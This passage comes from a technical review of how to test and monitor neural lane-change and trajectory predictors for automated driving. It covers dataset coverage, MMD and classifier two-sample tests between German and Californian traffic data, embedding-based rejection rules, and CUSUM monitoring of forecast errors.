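| Real night | – | 0.334 | 0.354 | 0.411 |

Measured by drift, images from the wildlife generator differed more from real night images than daytime images did, yet both detectors scored almost the same on the generated images as on real night images. The embedding came from a general image network and evidently reflected differences in appearance that hardly affected the detectors. In the opposite test, on wildlife images, drift in the embedding was a useful warning. The day-only classifier scored 0.073 on real night images but 0.282 on images from the driving generator, so testing it on the generated images would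 have made it look much better than it was.

Hashemi and colleagues trained the driving generator on real night images from the same collection, so the method can supply a condition that is scarce in the test set only if real images of it are available elsewhere. The generated scenes also keep the road users of the daytime originals, so they add darkness to the test set but not typical night traffic.

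### Do higher scores find more faults?

A coverage score is worth pursuing if datasets with higher scores reveal more faults. Vekariya and colleagues checked whether they do by using mutation testing, in which engineers train deliberately flawed copies of a network. The mutation score of a test set is the share of its inputs on which a flawed copy and the original disagree. The researchers trained 129 flawed copies with 15 kinds of fault, such as wrong labels or an unsuitable learning rate, for three tasks: recognising handwritten digits, house numbers and German traffic signs.

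Besides the ordinary test sets, they used "corner cases", which they made by altering correctly classified images with effects such as fog, rain or blur and keeping those that the network then got wrong. For each flawed copy, they compared the mutation score with LSCD, surprise coverage and accuracy. The table gives the correlations with the mutation score.

| Task | LSCD | Surprise coverage | Accuracy |
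|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.771 | 0.574 | −0.942 |
| House numbers | 0.878 | 0.020 | −0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.975 | 0.159 | −0.992 |
| Average | 0.874 | 0.251 | −0.954 |

Vekariya and colleagues conclude that LSCD can replace mutation testing, which is slow because it requires training many networks. LSCD took under three minutes to compute for all 129 copies, against about 100 minutes for a fast version of surprise coverage. But for all three tasks, accuracy is more strongly related to the mutation score than LSCD is. Both need the true class of every test input, so an engineer who can compute LSCD can also compute accuracy. The corner cases also favour LSCD because they are images that the network misclassifies, and the embedding of such an image usually lies far from the centre of its true class. The high correlation may therefore reflect little more than a rise in LSCD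 when the network makes mistakes.

Surprise coverage did worse. For house numbers, it fell from 0.62 on the ordinary test set to about 0.5 on the corner cases, while the network's accuracy fell from 92.8% to below 10%. An engineer who relied on surprise coverage would have preferred the ordinary test set, which exposed fewer errors.

Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization*, offer evidence in favour of embedding measures. For each class, they compute the share of test samples within a set distance of the class centre and the share that the network classifies with only middling confidence, which they take to lie near a boundary. They consider a test set good if it has few samples near the centre and many with middling confidence. When they sampled new test sets to meet this standard, the accuracy of two well-known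 image networks fell by more than 70%. The embeddings therefore helped to find inputs on which the networks failed. But a test set of difficult inputs does not represent normal driving, so its error rate can't be used to estimate the rate in traffic. A safety case needs one test set for finding faults and another, sampled from the conditions the car would meet, for measuring how often faults occur.

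Coverage of the network's individual units has a worse record. Cheng and colleagues proposed applying the pairwise count to units instead of road conditions, recording for every pair of units in a layer whether each is on or off. A 100-unit layer has 19,800 of these on/off combinations, or cells. Sahu and Carlan altered traffic-sign images to fill all the cells of this kind, and the share of stop signs that the network missed rose from 3.33% to 98.33%. This result is hard to interpret because filling the cells may have required images that no camera would ever record. Vekariya and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few inputs activated every unit, but testers could still find new errors afterward.

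A fairer test would extend the same test set in two ways, once with 500 samples from the emptiest regions of the embedding and once with 500 random samples, then count the distinct kinds of dangerous error that each addition revealed. Vekariya and colleagues did not use LSCD to select new data, so their study does not provide this comparison.

### Checking names and embeddings against each other

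Before relying on an embedding to reveal gaps in the data, an engineer can test it by deliberately creating a gap. If the data contain labels for night, the engineer can remove every night image and recompute the coverage score. If the score hardly changes, the embedding can't support a claim about lighting. Hashemi and colleagues had this problem with rain and snow. The general image network they first used gave similar embeddings to images with the same kinds of object, whatever the weather. They had to switch to a network trained to recognise weather, so someone had to name the condition before the embedding could reflect it.

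Embeddings can also help correct image labels. While studying rain, Hashemi and colleagues used images that BDD100K labels as daytime, but the vision-language model marked some of them as night. They checked these images and found that most had been taken at night. A count based on the original labels would have put those night images in the wrong cells.

For the lane-change predictor, a table of named conditions would immediately show that the highD recordings lack rain and darkness, which the predictor's embedding can't show. An engineer could still use the embedding to look for kinds of motion missing from the table. Suppose a few windows labelled K lie far from all the others, and the engineer replays the recordings and finds drivers who began to change lanes and then turned back. The engineer can then add "abandoned lane change" to the table as a named condition, with its own cells to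 fill, and measure the predictor's error rate on it separately.

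## Testing whether two driving datasets differ

Suppose a manufacturer trains a lane-change predictor on German motorways and wants to release it in California. De Candido examined this case with the highD recordings from Germany and the NGSIM recordings from California, which both fit an ODD of "motorways with clear lane markings, in daylight". If the two datasets have the same statistics, an error rate measured on German test data should also hold in California. If they differ, the manufacturer needs to know how, and whether the predictor performs worse in California.

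### Three kinds of shift

Let x be the motion that the predictor receives and y the correct class, such as "left change soon". Two datasets can differ in three ways:

- In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. Cars move differently, but a lane change follows any given motion as often as before. For example, traffic in highD is faster and less dense than in NGSIM.
- In a prior-probability shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. Lane changes make up 12.6% of the highD scenarios and 3.3% of the NGSIM ones. Changes to the right outnumber changes to the left in highD, while in NGSIM changes to the left are three times as common.
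- In a concept shift, the link between x and y changes, so the same motion means something different. The motion that precedes a left change is not the same in a country that drives on the left. De Candido also expects a concept shift as more automated cars join human drivers.

The remedies differ too. Engineers can correct for a covariate shift by giving more weight to the old samples that resemble the new traffic, and for a prior-probability shift by adjusting the predictor to the new class frequencies. Correcting for a concept shift requires labelled recordings from the new place, and so does detecting one, because p(y | x) can change while the inputs look the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that tests for covariate shift assume p(y | x) is unchanged, and that engineers usually can't verify this without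 testing it explicitly.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that both datasets come from the same distribution. It gives a p-value, the probability of measuring a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Engineers usually reject the hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of samples within each dataset with their similarity across the two. The Gaussian kernel gives the similarity of two samples as

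k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

which is 1 for identical samples and approaches 0 for very different ones. For datasets A and B, the squared MMD is

MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 · mean k(a, b)

where a and a′ are different samples from A, and b and b′ are different samples from B. If the average similarity is 0.6 within A, 0.7 within B and 0.4 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.5. If A and B come from the same distribution, all three averages should be about equal and MMD² should be close to zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, because the kernel belongs to a class called characteristic, as *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) explains.

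To find out how large MMD² could be by chance, engineers reshuffle the data:

1. Compute MMD² for the real datasets.
2. Pool all the samples, shuffle them, deal them into two groups of the original sizes, and compute MMD² again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times. *Kernel Mean Estimation by Marginalized Corrupted Distributions* (2021) uses 1,000 repetitions.
4. Take as the p-value the share of shuffled values that are at least as large as the real one.

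The constant γ sets the distance at which two samples stop counting as similar. If γ is far too large, every sample is similar only to itself, and if it is far too small, all samples count as similar. De Candido sets it to 1/(Dσ²), where D is the number of values in each input and σ² is the variance of the pooled data.

The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. In a synthetic experiment in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a slight local difference and a large overall one both gave an MMD p-value of 0.016, the smallest the procedure allowed. A p-value therefore can't show how far apart two datasets are. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compares 13 lane changes recorded in Phoenix with 200 from Waymo's public data, and also treats the size of the difference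 as more informative than the exact p-value.

### The classifier two-sample test

The other test measures the difference in units that are easier to interpret. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps:

1. Label every sample from one dataset 0 and every sample from the other 1, using equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle the samples and split them into a training set and a test set.
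3. Train a classifier to tell which dataset a sample came from.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would achieve.

If the datasets have the same distribution, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy on n test samples approximately follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). For n = 400, the standard deviation is 1/(2√400) = 0.025. The accuracy from guessing exceeds 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.025 ≈ 0.541 only 5% of the time, so an accuracy above about 54% is significant at the 5% level.

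De Candido cites this distribution but suggests 90% accuracy as an example threshold for declaring a difference. With 400 test samples, that is 16 standard deviations above chance. An engineer who used this threshold would treat two datasets as the same even if a classifier could tell them apart 85% of the time.

Lu and colleagues compared recordings from automated test cars that all ran the same software version. A classifier distinguished recordings from two different weeks in the same region with 53.3% accuracy, and recordings from two regions in the same week with 66.5% accuracy. With the roughly 20,000 test samples typical of their experiments, both results are statistically significant, but both fall below the 90% threshold.

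A test on a small sample can also miss a real difference. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, if the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, a test on 400 samples detects the difference only about 64% of the time, while a test on 1,600 samples detects it 99% of the time. Failing to reject the null hypothesis is therefore weak evidence that two datasets match, especially if the test set is small or the classifier is poor.

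Both tests assume independent samples, so engineers need to keep windows from the same track in the same split when they divide the data for the classifier. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention* (2026) applies this rule to highD and NGSIM for training predictors. For the MMD, engineers should shuffle whole recordings rather than single windows. Otherwise, the MMD values from the shuffled data will vary too little and the p-value will be too small.

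### German and Californian traffic

De Candido first removed the obvious differences between the two collections by converting NGSIM to metric units and reducing highD from 25 frames a second to NGSIM's 10. Each scenario covers six seconds, or 60 time steps. After balancing, each of the three manoeuvres (left change, right change and lane keeping) had 2,274 scenarios in highD and 500 in NGSIM. To check the tests for false alarms, De Candido also split each collection in two and compared the parts.

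| Comparison | Classifier accuracy | MMD p-value |
|---|---|---|
| highD and NGSIM, all manoeuvres | 97.25% | 0.001 |
| highD and NGSIM, left changes | 95.35% | 0.001 |
| highD and NGSIM, right changes | 94.25% | 0.001 |
| highD and NGSIM, lane keeping | 94.40% | 0.001 |
| Two parts of highD | 49.68% | 0.728 |
| Two parts of NGSIM | 48.63% | 0.452 |

The difference is very large by either test. De Candido plots MMD² multiplied by the sample size. This value is in single figures after shuffling but between about 650 and 850 for the real datasets.

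The table can't separate a concept shift from a covariate shift, although the two have different remedies. De Candido takes the results for single manoeuvres as evidence of a concept shift because p(x | y) differs between the datasets. But p(x | y) equals p(y | x) · p(x) / p(y), so it will generally change whenever p(x) does, even if p(y | x) is the same in both countries. For example, if Germans drive faster, their left lane changes will be faster too.

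Some of the difference may also come from the recording method. NGSIM contains tracking errors, which is one reason why *A Learning-based Discretionary Lane-Change Decision-Making Model with Driving Style Awareness* (2020) used highD instead. A classifier could recognise the dataset from these errors without learning anything about Californian drivers. De Candido also sets the distances to neighbours on one side to zero when a car has no lane on that side, so the number of lanes could reveal the dataset.

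The comparisons within each collection can't show whether it is uniform, because two random halves of any collection have the same distribution. A result near 50% shows only that the test works. De Candido concludes that it made sense to combine the two NGSIM sites, but testing that would require comparing one site with the other. Comparing the six highD sites in the same way would show how much German motorways differ when the camera and the processing stay the same.

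### What the shift did to the predictors

De Candido then trained the ten network architectures again, this time on three-second windows with five classes (L1, L2, K, R2 and R1). Almost all the networks trained on the German highD data scored above 95% on highD test data, but they all scored below 35% on the Californian NGSIM data, an average drop of 72%. On NGSIM they were therefore little better than always answering K, which would score 20% if the five classes were equally common and 33% if there were twice as many K windows as windows of each other class.

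The accuracy of networks trained on NGSIM fell by only 25% on average when they were tested on highD. But their accuracy was unimpressive even on NGSIM, perhaps because they had far fewer training examples, so it could not fall as far.

These results seriously weaken the argument from clustering. The recurrent networks, whose embeddings had matched the classes best on highD, fell below 35% along with the rest. Compact clusters of German test windows can't show where Californian windows will fall in the embedding space. When trained on NGSIM, the multi-channel CNN-III was almost equally accurate on both datasets, although its group had clustered worst. One network is not enough to establish a trend, but this result is the opposite of what the clustering argument implies.

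An engineer can therefore use a clustering score only to compare networks on traffic that resembles the test data. A safety case for California needs test data from California, even if the embeddings of the German data cluster well. The ODD description can't substitute for Californian data, because both datasets satisfy it.

### Running the tests on embeddings

De Candido ran both tests on the raw motion signals, 600 numbers per scenario, so the results are evidence about the recordings and not about any network's embedding. An engineer could run the same tests on embeddings by replacing each x with feat(x).

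Kernel tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows, and raw camera images have far too many. Embeddings have fewer, so the tests work better on them. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several ways of condensing images before testing. They altered sets of photographs and handwritten digits, for example by adding noise or removing examples of one class. Tests on the output probabilities of a trained classifier detected these shifts best overall.

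Embeddings can also help locate a difference. Lu and colleagues trained an encoder to compress road-test scenarios into 64 numbers from which a decoder could reconstruct them. They then looked for regions of the embedding space where the classifier's predictions clearly favoured one of the two weeks. When they replayed scenarios from these regions, they found more U-turns because of a changed test route, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that made the test car slow down. Unlike a p-value for the whole dataset, these findings can help an engineer decide what to record next.

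The disadvantage is that a test on embeddings can miss a difference between the datasets. Rabanser and colleagues point out that if the embeddings have different distributions, the inputs must too, but different inputs can still produce embeddings with the same distribution. For example, if a predictor doesn't use the distance to the car behind, a test on its embedding won't detect that drivers in the new country follow more closely. The missed difference may not matter for this predictor's current answers, but it could matter for the braking decision that depends on them.

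The choice of embedding also affects the findings. Lu and colleagues' classifier detected a difference between the datasets with embeddings of 10, 64 and 128 numbers, with an accuracy of about 54 to 56%. But the regions where they found differences using 10 numbers hardly overlapped with those they found using 64, and they found none using 128. An engineer who reports where two datasets differ should repeat the analysis with another encoder.

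### When a difference is dangerous

Many differences between datasets do no harm. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested detectors on 14 shifts in tables, images and text, none of them from driving. In seven of the shifts, the model's accuracy fell by less than 4.8 percentage points or rose. An MMD-based detector raised an alarm every time in five of these seven cases, including one in which accuracy had risen by 9.4 points. It also detected most of the harmful shifts, but it raised alarms for so many harmless ones that an alarm doesn't help an engineer tell the two apart.

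They explain that this is hard to avoid because a model's accuracy changes only if inputs move into or out of the region where it makes mistakes, whereas a comparison of distributions reacts to movement anywhere. They designed a detector that briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its answers on the new data while staying correct on known data. It gave the best balance of detections and false alarms, but still raised false alarms on several harmless shifts. They consider this a realistic limit for a monitor that works in feature space without labels.

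A quiet test isn't proof of safety either. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Lu and colleagues prove that

total variation ≥ 2 × (classifier accuracy − ½)

so an accuracy of 97.25% implies a total variation of at least about 0.94. If p(y | x) is the same in both places, a predictor's error rate can't change by more than the total variation. A safety argument would therefore need an upper limit on it, but the classifier test supplies only a lower one. The 53.3% accuracy between two weeks shows a total variation of at least about 0.07, and a better classifier might reveal that it is much larger.

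For these reasons, it is better to measure the harm directly where possible. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the samples that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new dataset and checking the model's answers on them. Labelling is unusually easy for the lane-change task, because engineers can record Californian traffic for a few more seconds and see which cars changed lanes. They can then count the predictor's dangerous errors and use that count as the evidence in the safety case. The two-sample tests can help them decide where to record.

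If the new traffic overlaps enough with the old, engineers can also estimate the new error rate from old data. Lu and colleagues weighted the old scenarios in each differing region by q/p, where p is the share of old scenarios that fall in that region and q is the share of new ones. They then estimated how often the test car drove uncomfortably in two later periods, and the estimates came within 1% of the measured rates. The method requires the embedding to retain whatever affects the measured rate. It would also work poorly for highD and NGSIM, because a classifier separates them with 97% accuracy, so few German scenarios could stand in for Californian ones.

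### Fine-tuning with an embedding penalty

Once engineers have labelled recordings from the new country, they can fine-tune the network, which means continuing its training on the new data. The danger is that it forgets the old country. De Candido addresses this with a penalty that keeps each new embedding close to the one the original network produced:

L = (1 − ζ) · L_ce + (ζ/M) Σₘ ‖feat_old(Xₘ) − feat_new(Xₘ)‖²

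Here L_ce is the cross-entropy loss on the new data, and the sum runs over the M new training windows. Training starts with two copies of the original network, a fixed one that provides feat_old and a trainable one. The trade-off parameter ζ (zeta) lies between 0 and 1, and ζ = 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning. At ζ = 1, the trainable copy would never change, because the classification loss has no weight and the penalty starts at zero.

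De Candido fine-tuned all ten highD networks on NGSIM for up to 100 epochs and plots the results. With ζ = 0, the gap between the two datasets reversed, with the networks doing better on NGSIM than on highD. With ζ close to 1, they kept their highD accuracy and still improved on NGSIM. Intermediate values, shown for the CNN-I and the GRU, gave results in between, so an engineer can choose how much accuracy on the German highD data to give up for accuracy on the Californian NGSIM data. In the opposite direction, from NGSIM to highD, ζ had less control over how much of its NGSIM performance the GRU lost, and the results varied more between training runs.

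The formula uses the old network but none of the old data. This is useful if a manufacturer can't legally export recordings from a country but can export a network trained on them. However, without the old data, the penalty protects German performance only indirectly. It limits changes to the embeddings of Californian windows, but not to those of German windows or to the last layer. The manufacturer therefore still has to test the fine-tuned network on German data, which may mean sending the network back to Germany.

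The penalty also has a disadvantage in California, because it keeps Californian windows close to where the German network had put them, and that arrangement, together with the German last layer, gave an accuracy below 35%. If the car will be sold only in California, there is little reason to accept this restriction, and ζ = 0 is the natural choice. If one network has to serve both countries, the safety case needs a separate error rate for each, because an average could hide a poor result in one of them.

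## Flagging unreliable outputs of a prediction component

A lane-change predictor that has passed all its tests will still make wrong predictions for some cars. A monitor can run beside it and flag outputs that the planner should ignore. Since the network already computes an embedding for every input, a monitor based on embeddings adds very little computation.

### A rejection rule based on cluster centres

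De Candido checks the class that the network outputs against the class of the nearest cluster centre in the embedding space. For each new window X, the rule has four steps:

1. Run X through the network, and record the output class and the embedding z.
2. Find the cluster centre nearest to z.
3. Look up the class that belongs to this centre.
4. Accept the output if the two classes match and z lies within a distance r of the centre. Otherwise, reject it.

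The rule works with any trained network without retraining. In the Euclidean version, the centres come from k-means on the training embeddings, and each centre takes the most common class in its cluster. In the Mahalanobis version, the centres are the means of the seven classes.

The Mahalanobis version builds on a score that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, derived from the softmax layer. It assumes the Gaussian model described earlier, with class means μₖ, class shares πₖ and one shared covariance matrix S. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of πₖ times the density of class k at z is

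log πₖ − ½(z − μₖ)ᵀS⁻¹(z − μₖ) = −½zᵀS⁻¹z + μₖᵀS⁻¹z − ½μₖᵀS⁻¹μₖ + log πₖ

The term −½zᵀS⁻¹z is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns these values into probabilities. The other terms give the softmax scores.

If the classes are equally common, the most probable class in this Gaussian model is the one whose mean is nearest by the Mahalanobis distance. A network that fitted the model perfectly would always predict that class. With no distance limit, the rule therefore rejects the outputs for which the trained network's prediction differs from the model's most probable class.

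The rule also needs a distance limit because of the cancelled term. Without that term, the softmax probabilities depend only on how the classes compare with one another, so an embedding far from all seven classes can still get a probability of 99% for L1. Only the limit r would cause the rule to reject it.

### Spread around which mean?

The derivation requires S to describe the scatter within each class. Lee and colleagues therefore use each training embedding's deviation from its own class mean, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives the same definition. De Candido's matrix uses deviations from the overall mean, so it also includes the differences between the class means.

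In a one-dimensional example, two equally common classes have means of −3 and 3 and each has a variance of 1, so the overall variance is 1 + 9 = 10. If S is the variance within the classes, an embedding at 0, halfway between the means, has a squared distance of 9 from either mean, which makes it a three-sigma outlier. With the overall variance, the squared distance is only 0.9, which is ordinary. De Candido's use of the overall variance therefore weakens the distance limit between the classes, where an input could be either a left or a right change.

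It can also affect the check that the classes match. With two classes, either matrix gives the same nearest mean, but with seven the nearest mean can differ because the overall matrix shrinks some of the directions between classes more than others.

The choice may matter less for unfamiliar inputs. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, compared Lee and colleagues' score with a version that ignores the classes and uses the overall mean and covariance. For a network trained on ten kinds of everyday object, both versions detected pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.939. Almost all of this detection ability came from directions in which the embeddings of familiar inputs hardly vary. A classifier restricted to those directions was 20.5% accurate, compared with 94.1% for one restricted to the nine directions with the most variation.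 Class means barely differ in the low-variation directions, so the two covariance matrices are nearly the same there. However, Kamoi and Kobayashi did not test De Candido's combination of class means with the overall covariance.

Neither matrix makes the embeddings Gaussian. Kamoi and Kobayashi consider a shared covariance implausible because a softmax layer compares directions, so it tends to spread the classes out like spokes. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the lengths of embeddings vary much more than the Gaussian model predicts, and that the usual score systematically accepts unfamiliar inputs with short embeddings. To correct this, it divides every embedding by its length before computing the means and the covariance. An engineer could easily try this normalization and the within-class covariance on the lane-change predictor.

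### Results with no distance limit

De Candido first set r to infinity, so the rule rejected an output only if the two classes differed. The table shows some of the results after ordinary training. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Network and rule | Accuracy before | Accuracy of accepted outputs | F1 of accepted outputs | Share rejected | Rejected outputs that were wrong | Inputs accepted and wrong |
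|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, Mahalanobis | 92.48% | 93.82% | 93.75% | 3.78% | 42% | 5.9% |
| GRU, Euclidean | 92.48% | 93.96% | 93.88% | 3.03% | 55% | 5.9% |
| LSTM, Mahalanobis | 91.29% | 93.87% | 93.68% | 4.66% | 61% | 5.8% |
| CNN-II multi-channel, Mahalanobis | 90.54% | 92.88% | 92.48% | 9.68% | 31% | 6.4% |
| CNN-II multi-channel, Euclidean | 90.54% | 93.28% | 67.34% | 52.97% | 12% | 3.2% |

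Out of 10,000 windows, the GRU would get about 752 wrong. The Mahalanobis rule would reject 378 windows, including about 157 with wrong outputs and 221 with correct ones. Roughly two in five rejected outputs would therefore be wrong, compared with one in 13 if the rule rejected windows at random. The planner would still receive about 595 wrong outputs, which is 6.18% of the 9,622 accepted and almost four-fifths of all the errors. These figures are approximate because they come from averages over ten folds.

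The Euclidean rule failed on the multi-channel CNN-II. It rejected more than half of the outputs, but only 12% of the rejected outputs were wrong, hardly more than the 9.5% expected from random rejection. Accuracy still rose slightly, but the F1 score fell from 90.50% to 67.34%. For each class, F1 combines the share of its predictions that are correct with the share of its cases that the network finds, and the score is then averaged over the classes. De Candido explains that F1 can fall when the clusters are impure, because the rule then rejects too many samples of some classes.

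In the extreme case, a class is not the most common one in any cluster, so no centre has its label and the rule rejects every output of that class. If this happened to two of the seven classes and the other five each had an F1 of 94%, the average F1 would be 67%, close to the measured value. If one of the missing classes were L1, the monitor would suppress every warning of an imminent left change while the reported accuracy went up. A safety case should therefore give the share of each class's outputs that the monitor rejects.

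K-means-friendly training made the clusters purer and reduced the Euclidean rule's rejections for this network to 12.12%. However, it lowered the accuracy of CNN-I, the multi-channel CNN-I and the GRU, and neither version of the rule fully made up for the loss. After k-means-friendly training, the Mahalanobis rule rejected 5.59% of the GRU's outputs, and the GRU was 92.24% accurate on the rest. With ordinary training and no rule, the GRU was 92.48% accurate on all windows.

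The planner also needs a way to respond when the monitor rejects an output. A predictor that assesses five nearby cars once a second produces 18,000 outputs an hour, and rejecting 3.78% of them would mean about 680 rejections an hour. The rate on real roads will differ because the test data were balanced, but the response probably has to be mild, such as leaving a larger gap. Ignoring a rejected output and assuming the car will stay in its lane would be dangerous if the output correctly predicted a lane change.

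### Setting the distance limit

De Candido sets r from the distances between each training embedding and its nearest centre. One option is to use a percentile of these distances. With the 95th percentile, 5% of the training windows lie beyond r. The other option is to use a fixed share of the largest distance, but this depends on a single extreme window and is hard to compare between networks. For example, with the Euclidean distance and ordinary training, all ten networks rejected every output until r reached about 15% of the maximum, and some multi-channel networks did so until almost 40%.

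A limit set from a measured percentile is safer than one looked up from a chi-squared distribution. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the correct class mean would follow that distribution, with 100 degrees of freedom and a 95th percentile of about 124, if the embeddings were Gaussian and S described the scatter within the classes. Neither condition holds. The measured percentile should come from held-out windows, because the network was fitted to the training windows and may place new ones farther from the centres.

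For most networks, accuracy on the accepted outputs rose as the limit r shrank, and with the Euclidean rule some got close to 100% when almost everything was rejected. But the GRU's accuracy fell again at small values of r. With the Mahalanobis rule after k-means-friendly training, the accuracy of CNN-I and CNN-II also fell again at small r, and no network reached 100%.

Tightening the limit raises accuracy only if the outputs it removes are wrong more often than those that remain. De Candido concludes that the GRU outputs rejected at small r were not the misclassified ones. Some errors lie close to a centre. For example, an L3 window with no sign of the coming lane change may sit in the middle of the K cluster, where the network and the nearest centre both give the wrong class. No distance limit can remove that error without also removing the correct outputs around it. A tight limit can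 also change the mix of classes by keeping mostly windows from the most compact cluster, even if that cluster is impure.

All the test windows came from the seven known classes, so these results concern mistakes on known types of manoeuvre. De Candido did not test whether the rule rejects types of manoeuvre absent from the training data.

### Whole trajectories and single frames

Many prediction components forecast a path, such as a car's position at each of the next six half-seconds. A path has no class label to compare with a cluster, so step 4 of the rejection rule can apply only one of its two checks, the distance.

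An embedding's distance from the training data can be a very poor predictor of a bad planned path. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, studied VAD, an end-to-end network that plans the car's path. They counted a frame as a failure if the planned path differed from the human driver's by more than two metres on average over three seconds, or if it caused a collision that the human avoided. They scored each frame by how unusual its embedding was compared with the training data. This score predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.500 for embeddings of the front camera image, the same as guessing, and 0.526 for embeddings of VAD's bird's-eye view of the scene.

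Small networks trained on labelled failures did much better, even from a single frame. For the two-metre criterion alone, a network given VAD's 512-number planning embedding had an AUROC of 0.868. A network given only 24 numbers from outside VAD's network (the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path) had an AUROC of 0.924, and adding the embedding lowered this to 0.917. Advani and colleagues repeated the comparison for other kinds of failure, including driving over the edge of the road, and adding the embedding never gave a statistically clear improvement.

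They tested small monitors on recorded drives, so a more powerful monitor might still extract something useful from the embedding. Even so, their results support requiring an embedding monitor to beat one that uses only ordinary inputs and outputs. De Candido compares the rejection rule with random rejection, which is a much lower standard. A fairer comparison would reject the same number of outputs, starting with those that have the lowest softmax probability.

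A monitor can also score well just by detecting turns. VAD's paths often pointed in the wrong direction during turns but seldom on straight roads, so the driving command, which indicates turns, predicted these failures on its own with an AUROC of 0.795. Among frames on strongly curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance.

### Adding up errors over time

Another approach is to check past forecasts against what the other cars actually did. Even a good predictor occasionally makes a large error, but a run of large errors suggests that conditions have changed. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) treats this as change detection and applies CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method from industrial quality control.

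Let eₜ be the forecast error at time t, usually the average displacement error (ADE), which is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions. Let f be the distribution of errors in familiar traffic and g the distribution after a change. CUSUM keeps a running total

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(g(eₜ) / f(eₜ)))

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold b. An error that is more likely under g increases the total, and one that is more likely under f reduces it. The total can't fall below zero, so a long period of good forecasts does not delay the next alarm.

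For example, suppose that errors in familiar traffic average 1 metre and errors after a change average 2 metres, with a Gaussian spread of 0.5 metres in both cases. The logarithm then equals 4(e − 1.5). With a threshold of 5, a series of six errors gives:

| Error (m) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the total | −2.0 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Running total | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 |

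The isolated error of 1.8 metres has no lasting effect, but three large errors in a row trigger the alarm. Raising b makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. If f and g are known and the errors are independent, no other method achieves a shorter worst-case average delay for the same rate of false alarms.

These methods monitor the forecast error, a single number per time step, instead of the embedding. They work with any predictor and react to actual failures, so feature collapse cannot affect them. But the error of a three-second forecast can be fully computed only after three seconds, so the monitor can show that recent forecasts were bad, not that the current one is. An embedding, by contrast, is available at the same time as the forecast. Error monitoring therefore suits lasting changes, such as a snowy road or an unfamiliar type of junction, but is of little use when a single car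 cuts in unexpectedly.

### Two kinds of normal traffic

Forecast errors also change for harmless reasons. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that errors in familiar traffic fall into two modes, one with low errors and one with high errors. They tested two predictors, GRIP++ and FQA, on three datasets. The high-error mode's share of the errors ranged from 5.9% (GRIP++ on the NGSIM motorways) to 42.3% (FQA on the city streets of ApolloScape). A single error threshold is likely to give false alarms in a busy city centre or react slowly on a motorway.

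The mode-aware CUSUM keeps a separate total for each mode. At each step it assigns the new error to the more probable mode, updates that mode's threshold from the spread of its last 50 errors, and adds the log-ratio to that mode's total. With GRIP++, it achieved an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.87 for ordinary CUSUM. In simulations where each mode tended to persist for a while, it reduced the average delay from 18.7 steps to 11.2. When the mode never changed, the gain was only 4%.

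The method assumes that familiar errors are a mixture of two known distributions. It also requires some knowledge of g, the distribution after the change. The delay was 8.2 steps when g was fully known, 9.1 when only its mean and variance were known, and 12.4 when only a minimum increase in error was known.

The false alarms are far too frequent for use in a car. Guo and Su define the false-alarm rate as one divided by the average time to a false alarm, so their rate of about 0.035 means a false alarm every 29 steps on average. In the simulations with persistent modes, the average was about 2,240 steps, or less than four minutes at NGSIM's ten frames a second.

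### Bounds on delay and false alarms

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, March 2026) presents a version that does not need g. It models familiar errors as a hidden Markov model, in which the traffic switches at random between low-error and high-error modes that the monitor can't observe directly. "Latent" in the title refers to these hidden modes, not to embeddings. The estimated switching probability ranged from 0.15 for cars following one another on a motorway to 0.91 in areas crowded with pedestrians.

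The monitor looks at pairs of consecutive errors, (eₜ₋₁, eₜ), because pairs also reveal how often the mode switches. It collects errors in blocks of m = 50 and computes the MMD, the measure of difference from two-sample testing, between the pairs in block k and the pairs in familiar data. Call this difference Dₖ. The running total is

Wₖ = max(0, Wₖ₋₁ + Dₖ − ζ)

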